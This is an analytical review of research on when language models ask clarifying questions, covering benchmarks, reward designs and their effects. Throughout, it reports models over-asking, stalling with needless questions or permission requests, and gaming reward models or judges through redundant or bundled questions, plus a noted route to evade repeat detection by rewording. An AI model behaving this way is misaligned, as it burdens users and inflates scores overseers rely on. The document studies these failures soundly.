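*CLARA* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) tests whether an ambiguity changes the result. The system answers questions such as "How common are TP53 mutations in lung adenocarcinoma?" from a cancer database. The wording leaves open, for example, whether to count all protein-altering mutations or only those that cut the protein short. CLARA runs the query both ways and asks the user only if the two results differ by more than 5 percentage points or by more than 10% in relative terms.

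Of 330 pairs of interpretations, 215 gave results within those limits. A system that asked about every ambiguity would have interrupted the user needlessly in those 215 cases. Some types of ambiguity affected the result far more often than others. Changing which mutations were counted changed the result in 79 of 82 pairs, while switching between primary tumours and all samples changed it in 19 of 124.

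Shukla and colleagues also tested the system on 120 questions written by a language model. For half of them the result was stable, and for the other half it depended on the interpretation.

| Policy | Needless questions (60 stable cases) | Missed questions (60 sensitive cases) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ask whenever the wording is ambiguous | 60 | 0 |
| Never ask | 0 | 60 |
| Hand-written rules to interpret the wording | 31 | 0 |
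| Trained classifier to interpret the wording | 2 | 1 |
| CLARA, combining rules and classifier | 13 | 0 |

CLARA missed none of the 60 sensitive cases but asked 13 needless questions, 11 more than the classifier alone. The benefit is uncertain, because a system that misses up to 6% of sensitive cases could still miss none in a sample of 60. The needless questions probably arose because CLARA asks by default when it cannot work out which part of a question is ambiguous, as happened with 22 of the 120. In the test, 18% of the questions it asked were needless, but the share would be about 29% with the mix of stable and sensitive cases found among the 330 pairs.

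The software around a model also affects how often it asks. In Huang and colleagues' runs, agents using the NullClaw harness requested clarification on underspecified tasks at a rate 17 percentage points above the average of the other three harnesses. On fully specified tasks, the gap was 6.3 points, so NullClaw's agents must have asked in at least 6.3% of runs where nothing was missing. Part of the difference seems to come from a greater readiness to ask even when nothing is missing.

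The effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs on underspecified tasks with NullClaw and in 3.0% with another harness, OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often with NullClaw (10.5%) than with OpenClaw (19.4%). A model's ask rate in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Since nobody answered the agents' requests in these runs, the results cannot show whether the agents would have stopped asking after a reply.

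### Is "clear" a property of the request?

All of these measures need a way to decide when a question is unnecessary. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that this should depend on the model as well as the request. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Asking which film the user means can help a model that knows both answers, but a model that knows only the 2016 film will give the same answer whatever the user says.

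Tang and colleagues define a request's world ambiguity as the number of valid answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model can produce. They propose that a model should decline to answer if it can produce none of the valid answers, answer if it can produce one, and ask a clarifying question if it can produce two or more.

To estimate that number, their method first asks the model six times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only this answer fits, for example by adding "in the 1967 animated film". It then answers the rewritten question ten times, and the method keeps the original answer if the model gives it at least six times. This filters out many invented alternatives, but not mistakes that the model makes consistently.

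Tang and colleagues found that most existing methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than chance at predicting whether a model could produce several valid answers to questions from AmbigQA, the dataset that Su and Cardie used. They also found errors in the dataset's labels. AmbigQA lists "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous because annotators had added different years to the question, although "latest" has only one meaning at any given time. A benchmark with such labels rewards models for asking needless questions and penalizes them for answering.

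The proposed rule has a weakness when a model can answer only one interpretation of a question. Suppose half of the users mean each film, and the model can name only the 2016 cast. Answering at once scores $0.5 - 0.5L$ on average. If the model asks first, it can answer the users who mean the 2016 film and tell the others that it doesn't know. If admitting this scores 0, asking scores $0.5 - c$ on average, which is better whenever $c < 0.5L$. So a question can be useful even if the model can answer only one of the interpretations, because it prevents a confident wrong answer. The rule also overlooks models that can search for missing information. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out interpretations that a model recognises but cannot answer, and suggest treating these separately in future.

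Model-dependent ambiguity is a problem for benchmarks that create underspecified requests by deleting details, such as Zhao and colleagues' AskBench. A model may be able to work out the missing detail or may not need it. Pu and colleagues checked for this by running agents on each shortened task several times without letting them ask questions. They called a deletion outcome-critical if the agents always failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if they always succeeded. Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. The other 18 had turned into different but complete tasks, as when "find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "find me all users".

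In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 often asked about benign deletions. With a basic set-up, it asked in 58% of trials on benign tasks and 74% on outcome-critical ones. When it had to write a plan first, it asked more often on benign tasks (88%) than on outcome-critical ones (77%), though this reversal may not be reliable because there were only 15 benign tasks. A benchmark that treated every deletion as a reason to ask would have counted all the questions about benign deletions as correct.

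Even a tested deletion can affect models differently. Of 31 coding tasks that Pu and colleagues classed as outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, even with three attempts at each, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. Sonnet could therefore succeed on almost half of these tasks without a question that GPT-5.2 seems to have needed.

Researchers could test whether a model needs a missing detail by running it on each request with and without that detail. If $q$ is the success rate with the detail and $p$ the rate without it, $q-p$ estimates the gain from asking, and the asking rule determines whether that gain justifies the question. The labels for which questions are necessary would have to be recomputed for each model and again after training, which makes scores harder to compare. A weak model might also get credit for not asking because it could not have used the reply. Requests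 that already contain the answer to the model's question avoid these problems, because the question is unnecessary for any model.

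## Does clarification training produce over-asking?

Testing the same model before and after training is the most direct way to find out whether the training causes over-asking. Zhao and colleagues did this with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one on questions with details removed (the missing-details model) and the other on complete questions to which they had added confident but wrong statements (the false-claims model). After training, both models gave more right answers and asked more needless questions.

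### A reward that rules out answering at once

Before the last turn, the model gets a reward of 1 for asking about the whole checklist, 0.8 for asking about part of it, −0.8 for asking an irrelevant question and −2 for answering. On the last turn, it gets 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and −2 for asking another question.

The table below adds up these scores for conversations of up to three turns, the limit in most of the tests.

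| Conversation | Total score |
|---|---:|
| Right answer at once | −2.0 |
| Two irrelevant questions, then a wrong answer | −2.6 |
| Two irrelevant questions, then a right answer | −0.6 |
| Two questions about part of the checklist, then a wrong answer | 0.6 |
| Two questions about part of the checklist, then a right answer | 2.6 |
| One question about the whole checklist, then a right answer on turn two | −1.0 |
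| One question about the whole checklist, one irrelevant question, then a right answer | 1.2 |
| The same question about the whole checklist twice, then a right answer | 3.0 |

Every shortened request has a checklist, so the model can always do better than an immediate answer by asking about something on it. Even asking two irrelevant questions before answering scores higher on average than answering immediately, if the final answer has more than a 30% chance of being right. If that chance is $p$, the final answer adds $2p-1$ on average, for a total of $2p-2.6$. This is higher than the −2 for an immediate answer when $p$ is above 0.3.

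Some of these questions may have been unnecessary even in training. When Zhao and colleagues checked 50 of the benchmark's shortened requests, they found a few borderline cases where the answer did not strictly depend on the missing detail. They built the training requests the same way, so the reward probably penalized some good direct answers.

The last three rows of the table concern when to stop asking. Once the first question has covered everything, a correct answer given straight away scores less than one given after a wasted turn. Taken literally, the formula rewards stalling. The actual training may have been more lenient toward immediate answers, because in tests on shortened requests the missing-details model rarely kept asking after it had completed the checklist. Either the training code accepted an answer as final once the checklist was complete, or the model usually needed both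 questions to complete it.

The appendices describe a procedure in which a model answers the original, complete question directly. But Zhao and colleagues do not mention this procedure in their account of the reinforcement learning, so the training probably included no clear requests.

Adding clear requests would not have solved the problem under these scores, because a right answer given at once would still have lost 2 points. In a two-turn conversation, an irrelevant question followed by a right answer would have scored at least 0.2. To teach a model to answer clear requests directly, the scoring would have to penalize early answers only when the request is missing information.

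### More right answers and more redundant questions

On requests with missing details, the missing-details model raised accuracy from 0.332 to 0.615. The share of conversations in which it completed the checklist before answering rose from 0.214 to 0.679. Its redundant questioning rate rose from 0.003 to 0.030. The table below divides this rate by the share of completed checklists, because a model that completes more checklists has more chances to ask a redundant question.

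| Model | Right answers, missing details | Redundant questions after completion | Right answers, false claims | Redundant questions after completion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 33.2% | 1% | 44.3% | 4% |
| Missing-details model | 61.5% | 4% | 62.8% | 33% |
| False-claims model | 61.7% | 17% | 54.8% | 52% |

On requests with false claims, the false-claims model asked a redundant question in 46.3% of conversations, or about 185 out of 400, up from about three before training. Chance cannot explain a change of that size. The model also gave fewer right answers to these requests than the missing-details model, which asked fewer redundant questions. On the medical questions in this set, the false-claims model asked a redundant question 68.8% of the time.

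The design of these requests helps explain the result. Each contains all the original facts plus false statements, so the user needs a correction and has no missing information to supply. In one example, a user asks about metformin, a diabetes drug, and wrongly believes that it works by making the pancreas release insulin. The model corrects this, asks whether the user really meant metformin, and answers once the user confirms. The question was needless because the user had already named the drug. But if the model had corrected the mistake and answered in the same message, the reward would have treated this as an early answer. Training with this reward can therefore teach a model to put a question between the correction and the answer.

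A stricter version of the test makes this a rule by allowing two turns and requiring the first message to contain only clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rule in 387 of the 400 conversations about false claims and scored 1.0%, compared with 84.0% in the ordinary test. It still corrected every false claim in 73.5% of the conversations. The false-claims model had the highest score, 26.0%. Zhao and colleagues describe the strict version as a stress test, not a picture of natural conversation. Its results are a poor guide to how much the training helped, because much of the trained models' lead comes from their habit of asking first.

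Training without rewards can also teach a model to ask redundant questions. In the same study, a version of Qwen trained only to imitate example dialogues asked redundant questions in 11.1% of conversations where the request was missing details, compared with 3.0% for the model trained with rewards. It also completed fewer checklists. At least on this kind of request, the reward led to less stalling than imitation did.

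### How many clear requests were there?

Zhao and colleagues took their clear requests from IN3, a benchmark introduced in *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) to test whether agents notice vague instructions. Training lowered the direct-answer rate on these requests from 1.000 to 0.625 for the missing-details model and to 0.500 for the false-claims model.

These rates come from very few tasks. Every direct-answer rate in the results is a multiple of one eighth, and every ask rate on vague tasks is a multiple of one seventeenth, so the sample almost certainly had eight clear tasks and 17 vague ones. Sixteen clear tasks would also fit, but IN3's test set contains only 13. The missing-details model therefore probably asked questions on three of the eight clear tasks, and the false-claims model on four.

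With three questions in eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the clear-request ask rate runs from about 9% to 76%. The strict test gives some further support for a real effect, since the missing-details model asked about four clear tasks and the false-claims model asked about three. Over both tests, the trained models asked in 14 of 32 runs on clear tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and the untrained Qwen asked in none of 48. All these runs probably used the same eight tasks, so they are not independent. Training probably still made the models ask about clear tasks more often, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

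It is also unclear whether the trained models had become better at telling vague tasks from clear ones. In the ordinary test, the missing-details model asked about 16 of the 17 vague tasks, up from 11 before training. That is a rise of 29 percentage points, compared with 37.5 on the clear tasks. On these small numbers, training seems to have made the model ask more in general rather than judge better when to ask, though it could hardly have asked about more of the vague tasks.

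Results on ordinary exams suggest that the habit has limits. The researchers gave the trained models complete exam questions and allowed a single reply, which a judge compared with the correct answer. A reply that only asked a question should have counted as wrong. The false-claims model got 99.2% of the medical questions right, so it can have asked instead of answering on at most 0.8% of them. The corresponding maximum for the missing-details model is 6.4%. However, the models had to end with one of the listed options, which is a strong hint to answer. Most requests to an assistant are more like the IN3 tasks, which are open-ended and have no such hint.

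Zhao and colleagues interpret the lower direct-answer rate as "a more conservative ask-before-answer bias" that developers can tune depending on how burdensome interaction is. They did not test such tuning. They used the same hand-set weights throughout and list the lack of a sensitivity analysis among the study's limitations.

A larger penalty for irrelevant questions might improve the model's choice of questions, but it probably would not reduce over-asking, because it would not teach the model to recognise a clear request. Scoring early answers by whether they are right is more promising. The model could then learn to answer immediately when it is likely to be correct, as it would be for many clear requests.

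Models can also over-ask without this kind of training. Qian and colleagues gave three older models ten tasks and told them to ask about missing details if the task was vague. Llama 2 asked 23 questions, of which only seven concerned details that human annotators considered necessary, and it often failed to stop. GPT-4 asked 24 questions, 16 of them necessary, and Mistral asked eight, seven of them necessary. Some of a trained model's over-asking may therefore come from the model as it was before clarification training, or from its instructions.

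Qian and colleagues trained Mistral on example conversations and report that it correctly judged whether tasks were vague or clear more than 85% of the time. This accuracy doesn't rule out over-asking, because 95 of the 108 tasks in IN3's test set are vague, and a model that called every task vague would be right 88% of the time.

### Penalties graded by the user's effort

*AskBench* leaves open whether a different reward would avoid the problem. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tested a reward that penalises burdensome questions. Their method, PPP, trains an agent to complete tasks, ask good questions and respect users' preferences. They used it to train Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, to find the functions in a program that need changing to fix a reported fault, and to answer difficult research questions by searching documents.

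The researchers shortened the coding prompts from an average of 194 words to 11. A simulated user held the full version and had one of 20 preferences, such as one question at a time or no questions at all. The simulated user also graded each question by the effort it demanded:

- **Low effort:** the full prompt contains the answer.
- **Medium effort:** the question goes beyond the full prompt, and the user thinks about it but has to reply "I don't know".
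- **High effort:** the user would have to do extra work to answer, such as reading code or documentation.

If $n_m$ is the number of medium-effort questions and $n_h$ the number of high-effort ones, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{preference}} + B - 0.1\,n_m - 0.5\,n_h$$

where $B$ is 0.05 if all the questions are low-effort and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues then left out parts of the reward to see what each one did. These are the results for vague coding prompts, with both scores out of 100.

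| Terms in the reward | Task score | Interaction score |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 38.59 | 43.70 |
| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 |
| Task and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 |
| Task and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 |

Training on the task alone lowered the interaction score by only 1.25 points. On the research questions, it raised the score by 2.00 points. These results are weak evidence that rewarding only task success teaches an agent to ask badly.

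Adding preferences without the effort terms had a larger effect, lowering the score on coding tasks by 5.95 points. One possible reason is that some simulated users wanted many questions. For one type of user, the reward subtracted a point for each question short of three, even if the agent had nothing left to ask.

The interaction score measures more than the quality of questions. A session scores 1 if its overall effort is low and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues also class a session as high-effort if the agent answers a vague prompt wrongly without asking anything, since the user must then find and correct the mistake. An agent can therefore raise its score by guessing less often, even if its questions are no better. After PPP training, the agent asked questions on 100% of vague coding prompts, up from 50%, so less guessing probably explains part of the score's rise from 43.70 to 75.55.

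The score also depends only on the most burdensome moment in a session. One high-effort question lowers it as much as five do, while an agent could ask ten low-effort questions when one would be enough and still get full marks.

The number of questions asked is better evidence of learned over-asking than the interaction score. In preliminary runs without the effort penalties or bonuses, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, of which 2.39 were good. With penalties, it asked 0.81, of which 0.72 were good. The penalties removed about 96% of the poor questions, but also 70% of the good ones. Adding the bonuses raised the total to 1.10, of which 1.02 were good. In the main coding experiment, the agent had asked about 0.5 questions per session before training, so training without penalties seems to have increased its questions several times over.

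Sun and colleagues report that, with the full reward, the agent's ask rate rose from 51% to 85% on vague research prompts but stayed low on precise ones. About one in 13 training prompts was precise. An agent can evidently learn to ask much more about vague requests without asking about most clear ones.

It is less clear which part of the reward achieved this. A question counts as low-effort if the full prompt contains the answer. This definition doesn't exclude cases where the agent has already read the full prompt, so asking a user to repeat something would carry no penalty. The penalties apply to questions that go beyond the full prompt, and an agent may mostly ask those when the prompt is already precise.

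The published formula also raises any reward below 0 to 0 before comparing attempts at the same task. An agent that fails after five high-effort questions therefore gets the same 0 as one that fails after a single high-effort question. Extra questions lower the reward only if it would otherwise be above 0. The agent could therefore learn to ask questions as a hedge, since the penalty is weakest when it is likely to fail. People who tried the trained agent did find some of its questions excessive or generic.

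### Questions that please a judge

Training can also favour needless questions because of a flaw in the scoring model. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict the next line in everyday conversations between two people. Another copy of the same small model gave each predicted line two separate 0-to-1 scores, one for how similar its meaning was to the line a person had written and one for how much of that line's information it preserved.

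The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 if the model could reason before replying, but the predictions became less human. The trained models assigned a lower probability to the lines people actually wrote, and their predictions never won in a blind comparison with those lines, while the untrained model's won 36.5% of the time.

Gandhi and colleagues list unnecessary clarifying questions among the tricks that raised the judge's score, along with very long replies, repeating what the other speaker had just said, and offering several alternative lines in brackets. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward for suitable length led to new ones. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

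The researchers do not report how often the questions appeared, and they were training a model to imitate speakers, not to help users. Still, the case shows that a model can learn to ask needless questions even when it gains nothing from the replies. The judge scored each line before anyone responded to it, so better simulated users would not correct this fault.

The same risk exists wherever a judge awards points for questions, as in *AskBench*. Zhao and colleagues had three judge models score the same 50 conversations. Each pair of judges agreed on whether the final answer was right in 96% to 98% of cases. Exact agreement was only 60% to 80% on the scores for earlier turns, which include the points for questions. A model therefore has more room to exploit one judge's quirks through its questions than through its final answers.

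### Needless check-ins in products

Developers say little about how often their own products ask needlessly. In its guide to prompting Claude Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model on rare occasions stalls deep in a long session, pausing for permission when it already has enough information to proceed. Telling the model to continue is enough to restart it. For agents that run unattended, Anthropic suggests telling the model that nobody is available to answer and that it should go ahead with reversible steps that follow from the original request.

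The guide does not attribute the habit to any part of training. In a separate post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic says it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. It adds that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. The post does not describe matching scenarios in which Claude has enough information and should carry on. Anthropic may use such scenarios without mentioning them, but if it does not, its training shares a weakness with *AskBench*.

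In Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Claude sorted the stops into these categories, and nobody judged whether each one was needed. Choices and approvals together were more than three times as common as requests for clarification. Some of the choices and approvals must have been worthwhile, for example before an action the user could not undo, but others may have left the user to settle details they did not care about.

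Users' interruptions also do not establish whether clarification training produces over-asking. In 17% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, users interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. That category combines unnecessary activity with technical delays, and users can answer a question they find needless without interrupting.

### How far is over-asking a learned habit?

The evidence that training teaches models to over-ask is strongest for redundant questions within a conversation. *AskBench* compared the same model before and after training over hundreds of conversations, and redundant questions increased most when the user had no information to supply. The evidence on clear requests comes from only eight tasks, which is enough to suggest an effect but too few to measure it. In PPP, the agent learned to ask about vague prompts and still asked little about precise ones,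 which is evidence against the idea that clarification training always leads to over-asking.

PPP differed from *AskBench* in its model, tasks, penalties and inclusion of precise prompts, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. A better experiment would train copies of one model with and without clear requests in the training data, and with and without a fixed penalty for early answers, then test them all on several hundred clear requests. If only the copies trained with the penalty over-asked, the reward would be the cause. If adding clear requests reduced over-asking even without the penalty, the choice of training examples would matter too.

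## How do trained models put off committing to an answer?

In AskBench, the redundant questions came after the user had supplied everything on the checklist. A model can also put off its answer earlier, by asking questions that get it little or no new information. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a conversation should go. A user asks, "Where is the City-County Building?" Several cities have a building with that name, so the model asks which city the user means. The user replies "Salt Lake City", and the model answers.

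### What stalling looks like

A model might put off answering by repeating its question. Suppose the user knows only that a building is in Utah. If the model asks again, "Which city is it in?", the user can only repeat that it is in Utah. Some reward functions, such as AskBench's, can give the model credit for asking again.

A model can also stall by asking a vague question, such as "Could you tell me more about what you're looking for?" This question suits any request, so the model can ask it without working out what is missing. The user may then just repeat the request: "I want to know where the building is." *InfoPO* (2026), a training method that rewards gaining information, includes a check for vague questions, because one could draw a long reply that changes the model's next action a great deal without supplying the missing detail.

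A model can also stall by bundling many questions into one message, such as "Which city is it in, are you planning a visit, when would you go, and will you need parking?" The user has to read all four questions to find the one that matters. If a reward gives full marks when any of the questions asks about a missing detail, asking more questions makes full marks more likely.

Sometimes the model asks the user for the answer they want, such as asking "Which street is the building on?" when the user is trying to find that out. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks which part of China's finance sector has the most potential, and a model that responds by asking which part the user thinks has the most. This gains nothing with a real user, who asked because they didn't know, though a simulated user might reveal a hint.

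Finally, the model can keep asking questions after it has every detail it needs. The user says "Salt Lake City", and the model asks, "Do you mean Salt Lake City in Utah?" The user says yes, and the model asks whether they would like the opening hours too. Both questions sound considerate, but the model could have answered as soon as the user named the city.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

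Ta and colleagues built RegretBench, a set of 6,287 ambiguous questions and 377 product requests, to measure how well models handle whole conversations. Each request has a hidden list of possible meanings. The model can put up to five questions to a simulated user, and the conversation then receives a reward of

$$R = S - C - P$$

where $S$ is 1 if the model identifies the right meaning and 0 if not, and $C$ grows with the amount of text the model writes. $P$ adds up penalties, including those for questions that do not separate the possible meanings, for questions after the meaning is clear, and for reaching the limit without answering.

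Nobody can compute the best policy for open conversation, so Ta and colleagues measure regret against a reference planner, a program that uses the list of meanings and the questions that separate them. The planner faces the same penalties and turn limit as the model. A model's regret is the planner's reward minus the model's reward.

Ta and colleagues consider regret together with success and the number of questions to tell whether a model answers too early or too late. Low success with few questions suggests that it answers too early, and high success with many questions suggests that it answers too late.

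| Model | Right meaning | Questions per conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 |

K2-V2 almost never asked questions and was usually wrong. K2-Think V2 used most of its five questions and still succeeded less often than GPT-4.1. Llama 4 Scout also stopped late, but less severely. It succeeded as often as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions, and its reward was 0.44, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4.1. The extra text and the penalties each accounted for about half of that gap.

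K2-Think V2's reward was far lower, at −4.24, but this exaggerates its stalling because most of the loss came from the length of its messages. If each message had been penalized as much as one of Scout's, the reward would have been about −0.09, still the lowest of any model on these questions.

The number of questions also depends on the user. When the simulated user gave vague replies, Llama 4 Maverick asked 2.03 questions, up from 1.63, and succeeded just as often, so its extra questions seem to have been a reasonable response. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.98, up from 1.07, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%.

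The kind of task matters too. Grok 4.1 Fast asked 1.2 to 1.4 clarifying questions on the general questions but 2.9 in product search, where its reward was slightly negative. Ta and colleagues also report regret on a scale where 0 matches the planner and 1 matches the best policy of answering immediately. Grok scored 2.01 in product search. Even the best of the three models tested there, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.99, so it did barely better by asking questions than that policy did by answering immediately.

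A model may answer too early in one conversation and too late in the next, and an average can hide both errors. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) avoids this by labelling every turn "clarify" or "answer". A model over-clarifies when it asks at a turn labelled "answer", and under-clarifies when it answers at a turn labelled "clarify". RegretBench includes only ambiguous requests, so a model that always asks one question out of habit can do well on it.

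Ta and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. The first added a sample conversation and a warning not to repeat questions, ask for the answer or list every meaning. The second explained when to ask and when to answer, with good and bad examples. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, the first prompt raised the reward from 0.566 to 0.571 but lowered success from 71.1% to 69.3%. The second raised the reward to 0.586 and success to 71.5%. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Ta and colleagues write that prompts can "fundamentally alter" a model's policy, which seems too strong for gains of 0.02 or less. They did not try either prompt on K2-Think V2 or Llama 4 Scout, which had more to gain from stopping sooner.

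Encouraging a model to ask questions does not teach it when to ask them. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers hid part of a user's message from tool-using agents. A prompt made the agents ask five times as often, but they succeeded no more often. The researchers also tried a bonus of 0.1 for moves that could make up for the missing information, such as asking for it, but 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the opening message.

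### Training the decision to stop

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, treat stopping as a separate decision and train the model to make it. They used 2,000 recorded conversations in which pharmacists questioned patients before recommending a medicine, and kept 400 for testing. They did not need a simulated user because the recordings show what each pharmacist did next.

At each point in a conversation, a language model reads the rest of the recording and lists the important facts that the pharmacist had yet to learn. If the list has anything on it, the correct decision is CONTINUE. If it is empty, or the conversation has ended, the correct decision is STOP. The model in training sees only the conversation so far and must either ask a question or stop. Its reward is

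$$R = S(1+\beta Q) + F$$

$S$ is 1 if the decision matches the label and 0 if not. $Q$ is 1 for a question directly about a fact on the list, 0.5 for one that is merely relevant and 0 for any other. The weight $\beta$ sets how much question quality counts. $F$ is a format score, which the model can earn only if its decision is right.

Once nothing is left to learn, even a sensible question scores 0, while stopping cleanly scores at least 2. By contrast, the AskBench formula could reward a wasted turn at that point.

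Wei and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on two sizes of Qwen2.5. The first alternative trained the model to imitate the pharmacists' next messages, and the second trained it to prefer those messages to irrelevant ones. The table gives the share of correct decisions separately for points where the pharmacist had finished and points where the pharmacist went on to learn more.

| Training | Small model: stops | Small model: continues | Large model: stops | Large model: continues |
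|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 16% | 98% | 52% | 92% |
| Imitation | 74% | 94% | 87% | 94% |
| Preference | 36% | 94% | 87% | 52% |
| Reward for stopping | 93% | 94% | 88% | 93% |

Before training, the small model kept asking questions at 84% of the points where it should have stopped. Training with the reward cut this to 7%, while the rate of stopping too early rose only from 2% to 6%. Both error rates matter because a model can learn to stop by stopping too early, as the large model mostly did under preference training. Imitation training taught the large model to stop almost as well as the reward did, but made its questions worse.

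Wei and colleagues also trained a version of each model without the stopping reward, the STOP examples or the instruction to stop. The small model stopped correctly only 2% of the time and the large one 33%, both worse than with no training. This suggests that rewarding only good questions makes a model stall more, but the missing examples and instruction may have mattered more than the missing reward.

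Multiplying by $S$ ensures that a good question asked at the wrong time earns nothing. Adding the terms instead worked about as well, with the small model stopping correctly 95% of the time and the large one 88%. This may be because a question cannot match anything on a list that is already empty.

The labels treat the pharmacist's judgment as correct, so if pharmacists tend to stop too soon, the model will too. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the model inherits the pharmacists' preference for short conversations. Some questions, such as whether the patient is pregnant, also come up so often that a model could learn to ask them of everyone. Wei and colleagues advise leaving such standard facts off the list, for example those that appear in more than 80% of a sample of conversations.

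The format score discourages bundling several questions into one message. A message with exactly one question earns 1 point, two questions earn 0.5, and three or more earn nothing. Without this rule, the model could gain from a "shotgun effect", asking several questions in the hope that one hits a fact on the list. Asking three questions instead of one loses 1 point, but it can still give a net gain if it raises $Q$ by more than $1/\beta$ on average.

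Users may sometimes prefer to give three short details at once instead of answering one question per message. AskBench's reward gives the most points to a single message that covers the whole checklist.

Wei and colleagues then deployed a larger-scale version in a live service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. Over four weeks, the model gathered complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were good. Conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in past data from a service staffed by people. The researchers treat the 93% as the live equivalent of correct stopping, but a model can also reach complete information by asking too much, and the purchase rate doesn't show whether this one did.

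### Penalties for repeating and bundling

IntentRL trains a small Qwen model to question users before another system spends perhaps half an hour researching and writing a report. Luo and colleagues first trained the model on prepared conversations, much as Wei and colleagues did. It asked good opening questions, but its later ones became repetitive or irrelevant, and it showed "stubborn reactions to user feedback". In one conversation, it kept asking similar questions after the user indicated they were redundant.

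The prepared conversations contained no such mistakes, so the model had never practised recovering from one. Luo and colleagues therefore added conversations between the model and a simulated user, and penalised questions that repeated an earlier one, were off topic or merely restated the request.

A well-aimed single question can score up to 3 points, including one for its format. The format rule is the same as Wei and colleagues', so a message loses half a point for a second question and another half for a third, with no further deduction for any more. But the first repeated question scores −3, the second −7 and the third −11, even if each is alone in its message.

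The rising penalty may matter less than it appears to, because IntentRL uses GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If some attempts at a turn repeat a question and the others all ask equally good new ones, the repeats get the same $A_i$ whether they all score −3 or all score −11.

Together, the penalties made a large difference. With them, 36.4% of the model's questions matched something the user wanted, compared with 12.7% without them. In a conversation of nine questions, that is about three useful questions instead of one. The questions uncovered 27.5% of what the user wanted with the penalties and 15.8% without them. Practice with the simulated user did not cure the repetition on its own, and the model trained without penalties did worse on both measures than one that had never practised, which scored 22.9% and 20.3%.

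A test on prepared conversations would not have shown any of this, because the scores there were the same with and without the penalties. That test scores one question at a time, after a history that contains no mistakes by the model. The live test detects repetition with the same similarity measure as the reward, so a model could learn to reword a question just enough that neither counts it as a repeat.

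IntentRL also can't stop early, because every conversation runs for a fixed number of turns. The penalties therefore teach the model to ask better questions, but not to ask fewer when the user has already said enough. Luo and colleagues set the number of turns at nine because the reports were best at that length and got worse at twelve. Going from three questions to nine added about two useful ones, so about two-thirds of the extra questions weren't useful.

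### Penalties that grow during training

Wei et al. and Luo et al. chose in advance which habits to discourage. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas et al. (2026) let the list of discouraged habits grow during training. They trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward came from a second model trained to predict which replies clinical psychologists would prefer.

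Every five training steps, a separate language model read 32 recent replies with their scores. It looked for flaws in the higher-scoring ones and could add one to a list of flaws to penalize. From then on, a reply's reward dropped by 0.5 for each listed flaw it contained. Flaws that no longer appeared were removed from the list.

The list gained 20 flaws over 200 steps, including stacked multi-part questions (step 37), disclaimers before an observation (step 87), menus of options (step 97) and hedged questions (step 112). Hedging here means softening the wording rather than asking a question to avoid being wrong. A second run, with conversations of up to four replies, produced a list of 13 flaws, including "Excessive stacked follow-up questions" and "Over-qualified hedging on simple asks".

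In one example, a patient said they had met their wife after her dental appointment and had ice cream. The model trained without penalties mistook this for a first date, asked what she had been like, and then asked whether the patient would rather talk about something else. The model trained with penalties asked whether the couple had gone to a special place or the outing was spontaneous.

When the model was trained without penalties, the scores from the reward model kept rising while the quality of the counselling fell. On MindEval, which grades conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6, the model peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.39, compared with 3.84 at the end of training with penalties. By the end of training without penalties, over 90% of replies had at least one of the 20 flaws, and the average was more than four per reply, compared with fewer than two with penalties.

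These results suggest that the reward model gave higher scores to replies that seemed attentive, with more reflection, reassurance and questions, even when these did not help the patient. The psychologists may have preferred warm, thorough replies without liking stacked questions, and the reward model may then have learned to give high scores to features that often go with warmth. Baldo and colleagues point out that one stacked question does no harm, but that the pattern becomes a problem when it spreads to most replies. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains a model to question patients, reports a similar effect. Early in training, its model repeated empathetic statements that raised its empathy score but conveyed little information.

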